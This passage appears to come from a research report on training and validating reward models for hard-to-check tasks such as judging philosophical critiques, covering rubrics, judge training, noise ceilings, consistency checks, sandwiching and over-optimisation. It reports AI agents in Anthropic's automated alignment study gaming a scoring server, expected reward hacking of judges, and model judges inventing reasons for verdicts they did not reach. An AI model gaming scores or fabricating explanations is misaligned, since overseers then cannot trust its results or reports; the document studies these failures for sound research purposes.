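The experiments used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Language models wrote the rubrics, mostly from reference answers. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The single-score version outperformed training on a judge's 1-to-10 scores without a rubric, with relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

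A further test on 1,000 HealthBench questions compared several ways of helping the judge:

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the question and response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric by physicians | 34.8% |

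A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians', as long as the model had a reference answer to work from. Experts could therefore save time by writing good answers and leaving the rubrics to a model.

HealthBench is a favourable test for this method because it also uses rubrics. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. The 7% improvement on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence, since those questions have an answer key.

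The weights mattered less than one might expect. The score was 37.2% with importance labels, 38.8% without them, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. Rubrics that used the same generic criteria for every prompt did poorly. LMCA's seven criteria may therefore work poorly as a ready-made rubric, because a judge who knows that a critique should be "strong" still has to work out whether a particular critique is strong.

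Reference answers are also harder to use for critiques. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, found that human-written reference texts can improve even strong model judges. But a position can have several good critiques that have nothing in common, and a judge who compares every critique with one of them may mark down the others.

### A rubric from a hundred expert judgements

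Experts may not have time to write an answer for every prompt. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) needed only about 100 judgements for one rubric. Their policy rewrites a user's question so that a search system finds documents that answer it.

1. Experts grade about 100 rewrites as 0, 1 or 2, depending on whether the search results answer the question, and explain why.
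2. The researchers turn the explanations into four weighted criteria: keeping the meaning of the question (0.35), keeping names and other key details (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15).
3. They check the model judge's rubric scores against expert grades that they had set aside.
4. They train the policy on a mixture of the rubric score and an automatic measure of the search results.

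The judge scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. A rewrite with 2 for meaning, 1 for details, 1 for specificity and 2 for form gets a rubric score of 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.75.

Yes-or-no rewards often give all the outputs for a prompt the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. If the policy succeeds 10% of the time and writes eight outputs, all eight fail in 0.9^8 = 43% of cases. Graded scores make this less common. In a test on real prompts, a yes-or-no reward differed among the eight outputs for only 6.5% of prompts, while the mixed reward differed for about 44%.

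A graded reward doesn't guarantee better results. With only the graded search measure, 41% of prompts gave the policy something to learn from, but the trained policy still found the answer in the top three results 71.9% of the time, the same as searching with the original question. Adding the rubric raised the policy's success rate to 74.0%, so the experts' criteria added something that the automatic measure lacked.

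Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard designed the method for fields without checkable answers, but tested it on general-knowledge questions with known answers. Their automatic measure relied on those answers, so a test on philosophical critiques would have to do without it. Such a test would take little work, since rating 100 critiques at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours.

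The main risk is relying on the experts' explanations, which usually made their scores harder to predict in Lin and colleagues' study. Wu's study gives another reason to doubt explanations. In it, 50 people chose between pairs of AI responses, then were sometimes shown the response they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. These were online workers reading unfamiliar texts, so philosophers might notice more. Still, a developer should keep a criterion only if it helps predict ratings that weren't used to write the rubric.

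### A judge trained on philosophical critiques

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* fits Qwen 3.6-27B directly to LMCA's overall ratings, without using the rubric. Normally, a model judging LMCA critiques writes out its reasoning before giving a rating, and researchers average several attempts because the ratings vary. Here, the model has to answer with a single digit from 0 to 9.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the researchers can calculate its rating from these probabilities without having it write anything. If it gives 20% to the digit 2, 50% to 3 and 30% to 4, its rating is 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.1. The result is the same every time. The untrained Qwen model's ranking error was only slightly higher without written reasoning (0.108) than with it (0.100).

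Training only this average to match the expert's rating would allow strange solutions. For a critique in the middle of the scale, the model could give 50% to the digit 0 and 50% to the digit 9, which averages 4.5 but amounts to saying that the critique is either worthless or excellent. The researchers instead set a target probability for every digit, using a bell curve centred on the expert's rating μ:

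target qₖ ∝ e^(−(k − μ)² / 2σ²), loss = −Σ qₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the model's probability for digit k, and σ sets the width of the curve. With μ = 3 and σ = 1, for example, the target is 40% for the digit 3, 24% each for 2 and 4, and 5% each for 1 and 5. The curve also allows for the expert's uncertainty, since the model is penalised much less for putting probability on 4 than on 9.

The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights instead of changing the whole model. They trained on five different splits of the data into training and test sets, going through each training set three times.

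The main measure was Cooper and colleagues' *weighted pairwise ranking error*. For each pair of critiques of the same position, a judge gets no penalty for ranking them in the expert's order, a penalty equal to the difference between the expert's scores for reversing them, and half that penalty for a tie. The error is the average penalty over all pairs for each position, averaged over all positions.

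Suppose an expert gives three critiques 0.90, 0.45 and 0.43, so the differences between pairs are 0.45, 0.47 and 0.02. A judge that reverses only the first two critiques has an error of 0.45 / 3 = 0.15, while one that reverses only the last two has an error of 0.02 / 3, or less than 0.01. Because each reversed pair adds only its difference to the error, random guessing scored 0.173 rather than 0.5 in Cooper and colleagues' 2025 tests. GPT-5, the best model at the time, scored 0.080. The measure ignores whether the judge's scores are too high or too low overall, and it cannot use positions with only one critique.

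The trained model beat the original on all five test sets. It closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though both Claude models wrote out their reasoning and averaged three attempts.

Three passes through the data were too few. On one of the five divisions, the researchers set aside a quarter of the training positions to monitor progress and trained for twelve passes.

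| Ranking error on one test set | Before training | After 3 passes | After 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English critiques | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin translations | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The longer run more than halved the English error, with only 262 training critiques instead of 343. At ten minutes each, an expert could rate 262 critiques in about 44 hours. By the end, the model reproduced its training ratings almost exactly, which often means that a model has memorised its examples and will do worse on new ones. Here it did better on new ones, but the result comes from a single division of the data, and the other four divisions might not show as much improvement. Error in the ratings also limits how closely any judge can match them. Epoch AI reports the dataset creators' estimate of this limit, a correlation of about 0.85.

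Most of the improvement came from weak critiques that the original model had overrated. For example, it gave 29% of the very weak model-written critiques a score of 0.9 or more. After training, it gave none of the very weak critiques in that test set a score that high. Lowering every score could have the same effect, but it wouldn't reduce the model's ranking error.

The trained model might also have learned to recognise a writing style instead of a bad argument, since language models wrote most of LMCA's weak critiques. To test this, the researchers had it rate rewritten versions of the critiques. Its ratings stayed very close to those it gave the originals, and it kept its advantage over the untrained model. The Mandarin results were less consistent. After three passes, the trained model did worse than the untrained model on two of the five test sets, though the longer run suggests that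 more training would help.

These tests show that the model hadn't only memorised the wording, but it could still be relying on cues that survive rewriting and translation, such as how many objections a critique raises. A harder test would use critiques that look alike but differ in one logical step, like the two that locate the "ought" in different premises of the Aunt Dahlia argument. If the trained model can tell many such pairs apart, it must be responding to the argument.

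The researchers did not train a policy against their judge. They expect reward hacking to be a major challenge, because a policy could find many weaknesses in the judge that never appeared among LMCA's critiques.

### Learning investors' judgement

The hedge fund Bridgewater has applied a similar idea to the judgements its investors make about what they read. Its researchers worked with Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that sells a service for training custom models. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes six tasks, such as deciding whether a news article matters to an investment professional or whether a central bank document indicates where interest rates are going. Investors find these decisions easy to make but hard to explain.

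Given a simple description of each task, leading models agreed with the investors about half the time. Instructions written by experts raised agreement to 74–78%, still below the 80% that investors said they would need to trust a system. Some of the improvement came from better categories. The experts split "relevant" into interesting and uninteresting, because some news, such as a small company's stock market launch, is relevant to finance but uninteresting to an investor who follows whole economies.

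Bridgewater first bought labels from non-experts to train its own model, but many of the labels were wrong. The researchers trained a model on these labels and used it to relabel the same documents. Where the new label differed from the original, either the document was hard or the original label was wrong, so they sent only those documents to the investors.

This saves a lot of expert time, but it misses errors that the non-experts make consistently. If they had marked every small stock market launch as interesting, the model would have learned to do the same, and those articles would not have gone to an investor because there would have been no disagreement to flag. A developer who copies this method for critiques should also send experts a random sample of the labels that the model and the non-experts agree on.

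The final model, based on the open model Qwen3-235B, agreed with the investors on 84.7% of test documents, compared with 78.2% for the best of the leading models. It made about 30% fewer mistakes and cost less than a thirteenth as much to run.

Su and colleagues argue that training captures intuition that experts can't put into words. Their figures partly support this, since training raised accuracy beyond what instructions had achieved. But written instructions had already added about 30 points to the best leading model's accuracy, far more than the 6.5 points by which the trained model beats it. Three of the six tasks also include finding where boilerplate begins or where original content ends, which requires little of an investor's taste.

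The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the companies evaluated their own model and have an interest in selling their product. The result is plausible because it fits what happened with LMCA, but an outside test would be more convincing. It would also help to know how often two investors agree, since 84.7% could be close to the best possible score or well short of it.

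### Numbers, checklists and written reasoning

The LMCA judge is a *scalar* reward model, which outputs only a number. A *rubric* reward model scores separate criteria, and a *reasoning* reward model writes an assessment before giving its score.

| | Data from experts | Cost per score | Ease of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Ratings or comparisons: a few hundred for the LMCA judge, often many thousands | Lowest: the model reads the text once and writes nothing | Poor: only the number is visible |
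| Rubric | Criteria for each prompt, or about 100 explained grades for a shared rubric | Moderate: grows with the number of criteria | Good: a low score points to particular criteria |
| Reasoning | Ratings, and ideally examples of good reasoning | Usually highest: often hundreds of words per score | Mixed: the text can expose a mistake, but may not give the real reasons |

Reasoning judges can learn from ratings alone if training treats the expert's score as the correct answer. *J1* converts judging tasks into this checkable form and trains models to think before they decide. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a reward of 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81, where ŝ is the judge's score and s is the correct score, both on a scale from 0 to 9. A judge that misses by three points still earns 0.89.

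Liu and colleagues trained judges on about 164,000 scores from gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model used in place of an expert. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a judge with 8 billion parameters reached 86.0 when it learned from the scores alone, and 89.3 when it first copied the larger model's reasoning. Human experts rarely write out their reasoning in enough detail to copy.

That judge wrote an average of 982 tokens per score. A version that wrote only 43 tokens reached 79.9. A judge with 14 billion parameters reached 87.8 without writing any reasoning, and 89.7 with a rubric for each prompt. On this measure, a somewhat larger scalar model did almost as well as a reasoning model with a fraction of the computation. However, Liu and colleagues found that such agreement scores did not predict how useful a judge would be for training a policy.

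Training needs so many scores that the compute used for each one matters. Liu and colleagues devoted as many machines to running their reasoning judges as to training the policy. When the judges compared outputs in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time, training took about six times as long.

Rubrics can be a faster way to make a judge consider several points. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained one model to write a rubric for each prompt and another to apply it, using only comparisons as labels. Together, the two models took 34 seconds to judge 100 examples, while reasoning judges of similar size took between 26 and 260 seconds. Judging the 5.3 million outputs from DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training on the same hardware would take about three weeks at 34 seconds per hundred and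 more than five months at 260.

Their rubrics are also easy to check. One prompt contains a long description of the horrors of war, followed by the question of whether a thumb war is violent. One reasoning judge chose the response about armed conflict, and another gave confused reasoning and made no choice. The rubric included a rule that the response must address thumb wars, which led to the right answer. A reader can see from that rule why the judge decided as it did, and could correct the rule if it were wrong.

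Written reasoning can be just as revealing. Claude Opus 4's explanation of its 0.9 score for the failed Aunt Dahlia critique showed which premise it had misunderstood. But a model can write a convincing reason for a verdict it didn't reach. Wu told model judges that they had chosen the response they had rejected, and asked them to explain the choice. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when it could see its original reasoning, but 52% of the time when it had given only a verdict.

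To evaluate critiques of philosophical arguments, a developer could use a scalar judge on every critique and a slower reasoning judge on a sample. Experts would then rate the critiques on which the two judges disagree, plus some on which they agree, in case both made the same mistake.

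## Testing the reward model without an answer key

Before training a policy against a reward model, a developer needs to know how often its scores are wrong. If there are no correct answers to compare the scores with, the developer has to use a substitute, and each substitute exposes some kinds of error and misses others.

### Ratings the model has not seen

The most direct substitute for an answer key is a set of expert ratings kept out of training. The developer should hold back whole positions rather than single critiques. A model that has trained on three critiques of a position may already have learned what the expert thinks of it, which would make the rating of a fourth too easy to predict.

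Ratings contain mistakes, so even a perfect judge would not match them exactly. The best score it could get is the *noise ceiling*. The classical error model treats each rating X as the critique's true score T plus an error E that is unrelated to T. Reliability is then the share of the variance in ratings that comes from the true scores:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

A perfect judge gives every critique its true score. Since E is unrelated to T, the covariance between the judge's scores and the ratings is just Var(T). Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

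Var(T) / (SD(T) × SD(X)) = SD(T) / SD(X) = √reliability

For LMCA, Cooper and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 0.85 from the agreement between raters. That corresponds to a reliability of 0.85², or about 0.72, so about 28% of the variance in the ratings is error. Two experts with this reliability would correlate at about 0.72. A judge can therefore match an expert better than a second expert does and still have room to improve.

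Better ratings raise the ceiling. If four experts make independent errors, the reliability of their average is 4 × 0.72 / (1 + 3 × 0.72) = 0.91, and the ceiling is 0.95. Rechecking ratings also helps. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, if the panel's final average on the 52 jointly rated critiques is the truth, a perfect judge would be 0.126 away from Emery Cooper's first ratings but only 0.079 away from the ratings she had checked. GPT-5 was 0.206 away from her first ratings, so it had room to improve, but much less than the full 0.206.

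The true score T in this model is only what raters like these would give on average if their individual errors cancelled out. If philosophers in general overrate a certain kind of objection, that mistake is part of T, and a judge that shares the mistake gets a higher score than one that avoids it.

A fitted judge can also exceed the ceiling by learning one rater's habits. Cooper rated all but 16 of LMCA's 1,461 critiques. A ceiling estimated from agreement between different people counts her personal habits as noise, but a model trained on her ratings can learn them. The test ratings should therefore come from experts who supplied none of the training ratings.

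Epoch AI reports a correlation across all critiques, which partly reflects whether a judge can tell which positions are easy to attack. Policy training compares critiques of the same position, so a more relevant statistic would measure how well the judge ranks those. It can be computed only for positions with at least two rated critiques, which were 279 of the 442 in LMCA's first release.

A developer with few expert ratings might compare the reward model with another model judge instead, but this is risky because models can make the same mistakes. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), several language models judged whether summaries were supported by their source articles, and matched human labels 70–74% of the time. If two such models made independent errors, they would agree on about 60% of summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 89%, although human raters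 agreed with one another on only 73%. Errors in the human labels could explain some of the difference, but Gehrmann concludes that the models rely on similar features of the text. A reward model that relied on those features would agree with both models even when they were wrong.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues combined LMCA with two other tests to form the Conceptual Reasoning Index. A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing, and 100 corresponds to the highest possible score on every part.

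| Part | What it tests | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Whether a model's ratings of critiques match the experts' | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Whether its stated beliefs and preferences fit together logically, on 567 checks | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Whether it answers 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory correctly | 20% | 100 |

The ceiling for the whole index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. On 10 August 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5, scored 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to start approaching LMCA's ceiling about a year later.

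A developer choosing a model to turn into a judge should look at its scores on the separate parts of the index. A gain of 15 points on ACCoRD raises the index by 3 points, the same as a gain of 5 points on LMCA, but the ACCoRD gain is not evidence that the model rates critiques better. DTBench no longer separates the best models, since Anthropic's Fable 5 gets 98% of its questions right.

### Answers that contradict each other

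A developer can find some errors without any ratings by checking whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes the general method. The developer chooses questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, whatever those answers are. If the model's answers break that relation, at least one is wrong.

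Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the claim that moral facts exist. In a separate conversation, it gives 0.5 to the claim that moral facts exist and people can know them. The second claim can't be more probable than the first, because it can be true only if the first is. Philosophers who disagree about moral facts can all see that these probabilities are inconsistent, but they can't tell from the inconsistency which one to change.

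ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) consists of constraints like this one, on both probabilities and preferences. Models wrote nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, but only the 567 that Cooper and colleagues checked themselves count towards the index. Checking matters because a badly worded constraint can make sensible answers look contradictory.

Models also vary a little from one run to the next, so a test needs some tolerance. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts. If the model gives probability p to an event and q to the event not happening, the guaranteed profit is

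−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

If a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6, the two add up to 1.1 instead of 1, and someone betting against the model can make a profit of 0.01. Paleka and colleagues set the threshold for failure at this profit. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 are also off by 0.1, but the profit is 0.057, because the same error gives a larger profit when one of the probabilities is close to 0 or 1. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of these checks on questions from prediction markets.

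Because forecasts eventually come true or false, Paleka and colleagues could test whether consistent models are also more accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. On the prediction-market questions, violations of the rule for conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, while the models' error rates on a general exam benchmark had a correlation of only 0.55. Other checks were much less informative. The correlation for contradictions between an event and its negation was 0.60 on these questions, and −0.36 on questions written from news articles.

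However, making a model more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate in Paleka and colleagues' experiments. They adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove particular kinds of contradiction. The adjusted forecasts passed more checks of those kinds but did not reliably improve on other checks. In their models, consistency was probably more a result of good forecasting than a cause of it. A developer who trained a model for consistency could no longer use consistency as a test of its accuracy.

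Consistency is necessary but not sufficient for good judgement. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes several of the ten types of check that Paleka and colleagues used, including those on negations and paraphrases. A model that was certain of every claim in a coherent but false theory would pass all of them. Oesterheld likewise found in *A preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure* that judges' consistency across rewordings of LMCA critiques was only weakly related to their judging skill.

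ACCoRD tests a language model's stated beliefs, but a scalar reward model only outputs a number for each text. Some checks on such numbers are useless. For example, a reward model that scores A above B and B above C will always score A above C. A useful check needs two texts whose correct scores have a known order. Suppose one position is that approval voting always removes the need to vote strategically, and another is that it usually does. A critique that refutes the second position also refutes the first, so its strength score should be at least as high against the first. If the reward model scores it lower against the first, the developer has found an error without having to decide how good approval voting is.

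### Tasks with hidden answers

Another approach is to test a supervision method on questions with known answers, which are hidden until the end. The best-known version is *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The name refers to the model's ability on the chosen task, which is above that of non-experts and below that of experts. The non-experts supervise the model using any method except help from the experts, who then check the result.

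Bowman and colleagues describe two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust the model until they are satisfied with it, and the experts then judge whether they were right to be satisfied. In the outer loop, researchers change the supervision method and start again. The aim is a method that works the first time, because no expert will be able to point out a failure in work that no one can check.

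Their own experiment was simpler. People answered multiple-choice exam questions with the help of a chatbot that they could question but not retrain, and published answers took the place of the experts. On their own, participants were right 57.2% of the time, and with the chatbot 75.4%. The published estimate for experts is 90.0%. The *performance gap recovered* is the share of the distance from the baseline to the best achievable result:

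(75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2) = 0.55

The share of the gap recovered depends on the baseline. The chatbot alone reached 65.6% with its best prompting method. From that baseline, the participants recovered only 9.8 / 24.4 = 0.40 of the gap. This figure is fairer for a developer who could have used the chatbot's own answers.

The participants were also overconfident. When their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was right 81% of the time. This happened even though they saw the correct answer after every question, which let them learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked. In a field with no known answers, they would have had to decide when to trust the chatbot without that feedback.

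*Weak-to-strong generalisation*, which Burns and colleagues studied in 2023, replaces the less capable people with a less capable model. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies the test to reward models:

1. Researchers train a small reward model on correct preference labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labels new pairs of responses, sometimes wrongly.
3. A larger model, the strong student, trains only on those labels.
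4. The researchers train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out the best it could have done.

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 65% of the time, the student 77%, and the copy of the student trained on correct labels 85%. The student has recovered (77 − 65) / (85 − 65) = 0.6 of the gap between the supervisor and the copy. The student can outperform the supervisor if the supervisor's mistakes are scattered, because the larger model learns the pattern behind the labels and ignores the exceptions. If the supervisor always makes the same mistake, the student learns it as part of the pattern. The measure is unstable when the gap is small. With a gap of two points, a one-point error in measuring the student's accuracy changes the result by 0.5.

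Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports a much stronger result from 2026. Two researchers spent a week improving four of the most promising methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a set of chat data, using a small open model as the student and a smaller one as its teacher. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days and recovered 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

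In this study, the agents could submit their methods to a server that scored them, and some gamed the score in ways Anthropic had not anticipated. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement vanished in production. A search that scores hundreds of attempts against the same hidden answers can find methods that suit those particular models and questions. Anthropic could discover this problem because it was able to try the methods elsewhere, but a developer working on philosophy might not have that option.

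### From checkable to uncheckable questions

Anthropic argues that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would also help with problems whose results nobody can grade. The argument has some merit, because a supervisor who gets tired, misreads a text or trusts a fluent answer will probably do so in any subject. If a method fails to correct such mistakes in medicine, where researchers can measure them, there is little reason to expect it to correct them in ethics.

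When a method works on checkable questions, that is weaker evidence about uncheckable ones than when it fails. Large models have been trained on a great deal of correct mathematics and medicine, so poor labels may be enough to draw out what they have already learned. Bowman and colleagues point out that their chatbot had been trained to some extent on questions like those in their experiment. But models' training data on philosophy includes good and bad reasoning on every side, and a weak supervisor's labels may draw out either. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment also found the chatbot more helpful on factual questions than on questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was. Similarly, the peer-prediction scores that Qiu and colleagues tested tracked accuracy closely in mathematics and hardly at all in the humanities.

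The Conceptual Reasoning Index includes DTBench, whose questions come from decision theory, a branch of philosophy, but have correct answers. The best models now get nearly all of them right but still fall well short of the ceiling on LMCA. These results also suggest that being able to solve a field's questions with correct answers doesn't make a model as good at judging the field's arguments.

A developer can test the transfer in stages. The first group of test items is law school admission questions about which fact would refute an argument. These have an answer key, and Cooper and colleagues point out that answering them amounts to judging centrality. The second group is LMCA's critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument, which have no official key, though anyone who follows the logic can settle them. The third is critiques that rest on intuitions about freedom. If a supervision method recovers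 0.8 of the gap in the first group and 0.3 in the second, the developer has good reason not to rely on it in the third. If it recovers 0.8 in both, the case for relying on it is better, but the third group still differs in the most important way, because following the logic is not enough to settle its critiques.

### Planted flaws and harmless changes

A developer can also create an answer key by planting known flaws in good texts, as McAleese and colleagues did with computer code. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues released FindTheFlaws, a collection of reasoning with annotated errors, for research on scalable oversight.

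Suppose a philosopher takes a sound critique and changes the meaning of "free" halfway through. The reward model should give the flawed version a lower score, but it might do so only because the edit made the prose clumsier. To check this, the philosopher can write a second version of the original, with an equally long edit in the same place that leaves the argument intact. If, across many such critiques, the average score falls by 0.30 for the flawed versions and 0.25 for the intact ones, only 0.05 of the drop reflects the flaw and the rest comes from the editing.

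Failing this test is strong evidence against a reward model, because the developer knows exactly which flaws it missed, but passing is evidence only about the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant. A reward model might detect every shift in meaning yet miss every critique that attacks a claim the author didn't make. The developer should keep some kinds of flaw out of training, so the test includes flaws the reward model wasn't trained on.

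A developer can test for the opposite mistake by making changes that should not affect the verdict. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* treats this as the simplest kind of consistency, in which near-identical inputs should produce near-identical outputs. For a reward model that compares two critiques, the developer can swap their order. Suppose the model changes its verdict in 20 of 100 pairs. It is choosing by position in those 20, so it is right in exactly one of the two orders for each pair. If it is right on 70 of the other 80, its accuracy averaged over both orders is 80%. Without the swap test, the developer would not know that a fifth of the verdicts depended on which critique came first.

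Style is a particular concern with LMCA because its model-written critiques tend to be weak. Suppose half the critiques come from models and have an average rating of 0.15, the rest average 0.50, and ratings within each half have a standard deviation of 0.25. A judge that had no ability to assess arguments, but could tell which critiques were model-written and gave each one its group's average, would have a correlation of 0.57 with the ratings.

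Rewriting critiques in another style is one way to detect whether the reward model is judging them by who wrote them. It takes less work to measure the reward model's performance on model-written critiques alone, where recognising the author doesn't help. The developer can also fit a simple predictor that uses only the author and the word count. If the reward model performs barely better than this predictor, it may have learned little beyond author and length.

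Testing the effect of length takes more care than testing the effect of order, because length is sometimes relevant. Under LMCA's guide, raters score critiques for dead weight, so adding a paragraph of padding should lower the score a little or leave it unchanged. Adding a paragraph with a new, sound objection may raise it. The developer should test both additions, because a reward model that ignored length completely would pass the first test and could fail the second.

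### Results that arrive later

Some judgements can be checked later. If a reward model scores arguments about whether a treaty will survive until 2030, the developer can store the scores now and compare them with what happens. The scores must be recorded before the event, because the training data of a later model may include the outcome. For this reason, Paleka and colleagues used only questions about events later than their models' training data.

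They also wrote 900 questions about events up to 2028 and built 3,000 consistency checks from them. Researchers can run the checks now and later see whether the models that passed them forecast better. This would show whether the link they measured between consistency and accuracy on questions that resolved within a few months also holds over several years.

An outcome is also a noisy measure of the quality of a judgement. A sound argument that an event has a 70% chance will look wrong three times in ten. A good research plan can fail because an assistant leaves or a competitor publishes first. The formula for the noise ceiling also applies here. If only a quarter of the variance in projects' results comes from the quality of their plans, a perfect judge of plans would correlate with the results at √0.25, or 0.5, so a reward model with a correlation of 0.4 would be performing very well.

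If a laboratory carries out only the plans that its reward model scores highly, it will notice the bad ones among them, but it will never learn which rejected plans would have succeeded. To catch those errors, it also has to carry out a few low-scoring plans, preferably chosen at random. This is expensive, and people will resist spending four months on a project that looks poor.

For most philosophical critiques, no later event will show whether the critique is right. Experts may change their minds after years of published replies, and correctly predicting that change would be some evidence in a reward model's favor, but the model would still be predicting what experts think.

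### A test plan for a judge of research proposals

Suppose a laboratory has trained a reward model to score 1,000-word plans for four-month AI safety projects. The laboratory could run the following tests, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources. The results below are invented.

1. **Contradictions.** Take 100 plans and double the stated cost of each without changing anything else. No score should rise. If 15 do, the reward model may be treating a large budget as a sign of ambition.
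2. **Planted flaws.** Experts edit 60 good plans, once to introduce a serious flaw, such as removing the comparison group, and once harmlessly. The reward model scores the flawed version lower in 51 cases, or 85%, with a 95% interval of roughly 76% to 94%. If seven of the nine misses involve comparison groups, the laboratory knows what to add to the training data.
3. **New expert ratings.** Three experts who supplied no training data separately rate 120 plans, four for each of 30 research questions. At half an hour per rating, this takes 180 hours. Suppose any two experts correlate at 0.4, which may be optimistic given how little TASTE's researchers agreed before discussion. The average of three ratings then has a reliability of 0.67, and the ceiling is 0.82. A reward model that correlates with the average at 0.60 would correlate with the experts' error-free scores at about 0.60 / 0.82 =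 0.73.
4. **Weaker supervisors.** Train one copy of the model on students' unaided ratings and another on ratings by students with an assistant. They correlate with the new expert ratings at 0.35 and 0.50. Since the original, trained on experts' ratings, reached 0.60, the assistant recovered (0.50 − 0.35) / (0.60 − 0.35) = 0.6 of the gap. This is the laboratory's best evidence on whether the same kind of help would improve ratings of plans too difficult for its experts.
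5. **Completed projects.** For six of the questions, carry out the highest-scoring plan and one drawn at random from the other three. The researchers who do the work and those who assess the results shouldn't know the scores.

Because the last test has only six pairs, its result will be unclear unless it is extreme. A reward model that guessed would pick the better project in all six pairs about 2% of the time, and in at least five about 11% of the time. A reward model that is right in three-quarters of such pairs would still get three or fewer correct about 17% of the time. The laboratory should therefore add a few pairs every year.

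The laboratory should also leave a third of the rated and edited plans unused until it has finished adjusting the reward model. Each time someone changes the model in response to a test result, the plans in that test become a little more like training data. The reward model's agreement with experts can also fall once a policy starts training against it, so the laboratory will need new expert ratings of the plans the policy writes.

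## Training a model against the reward model

A reward model that ranks existing critiques well can still be a bad training target. During training, the policy's outputs move towards those the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. At first this usually improves the expert reward too, but past some point it leads to over-optimisation.

### How the two rewards part

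In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured where this happens. Tracking the expert reward throughout training would have taken a huge number of human ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the expert. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of outputs labelled with the larger model's preferences.

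They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which an unchanged policy writes n outputs and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy reward. Both methods move the outputs away from what the original policy would typically write. Gao and colleagues measured this distance, d, as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1) / n. The expert reward followed two formulas:

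best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast the expert reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The table uses invented values for critiques, with α = 1, β = 0.25 and a proxy reward of 1.2 per unit of distance. The original policy's average critique has a reward of 0.

| Critiques written for each one kept | Distance | Proxy reward | Expert reward |
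|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 2.41 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 3.44 | 0.81 |

The expert reward peaks when the developer picks the best of about 150 critiques. Picking the best of 10,000 instead of the best of 16 more than doubles the proxy reward but gives worse critiques.

Part of the gap between the two columns is luck. The critique that scores highest out of 150 is probably good, but it is probably also one that the reward model happens to overrate. If the reward model's errors are independent of quality and both follow a bell curve, the expected gain in expert reward is the gain in proxy reward multiplied by

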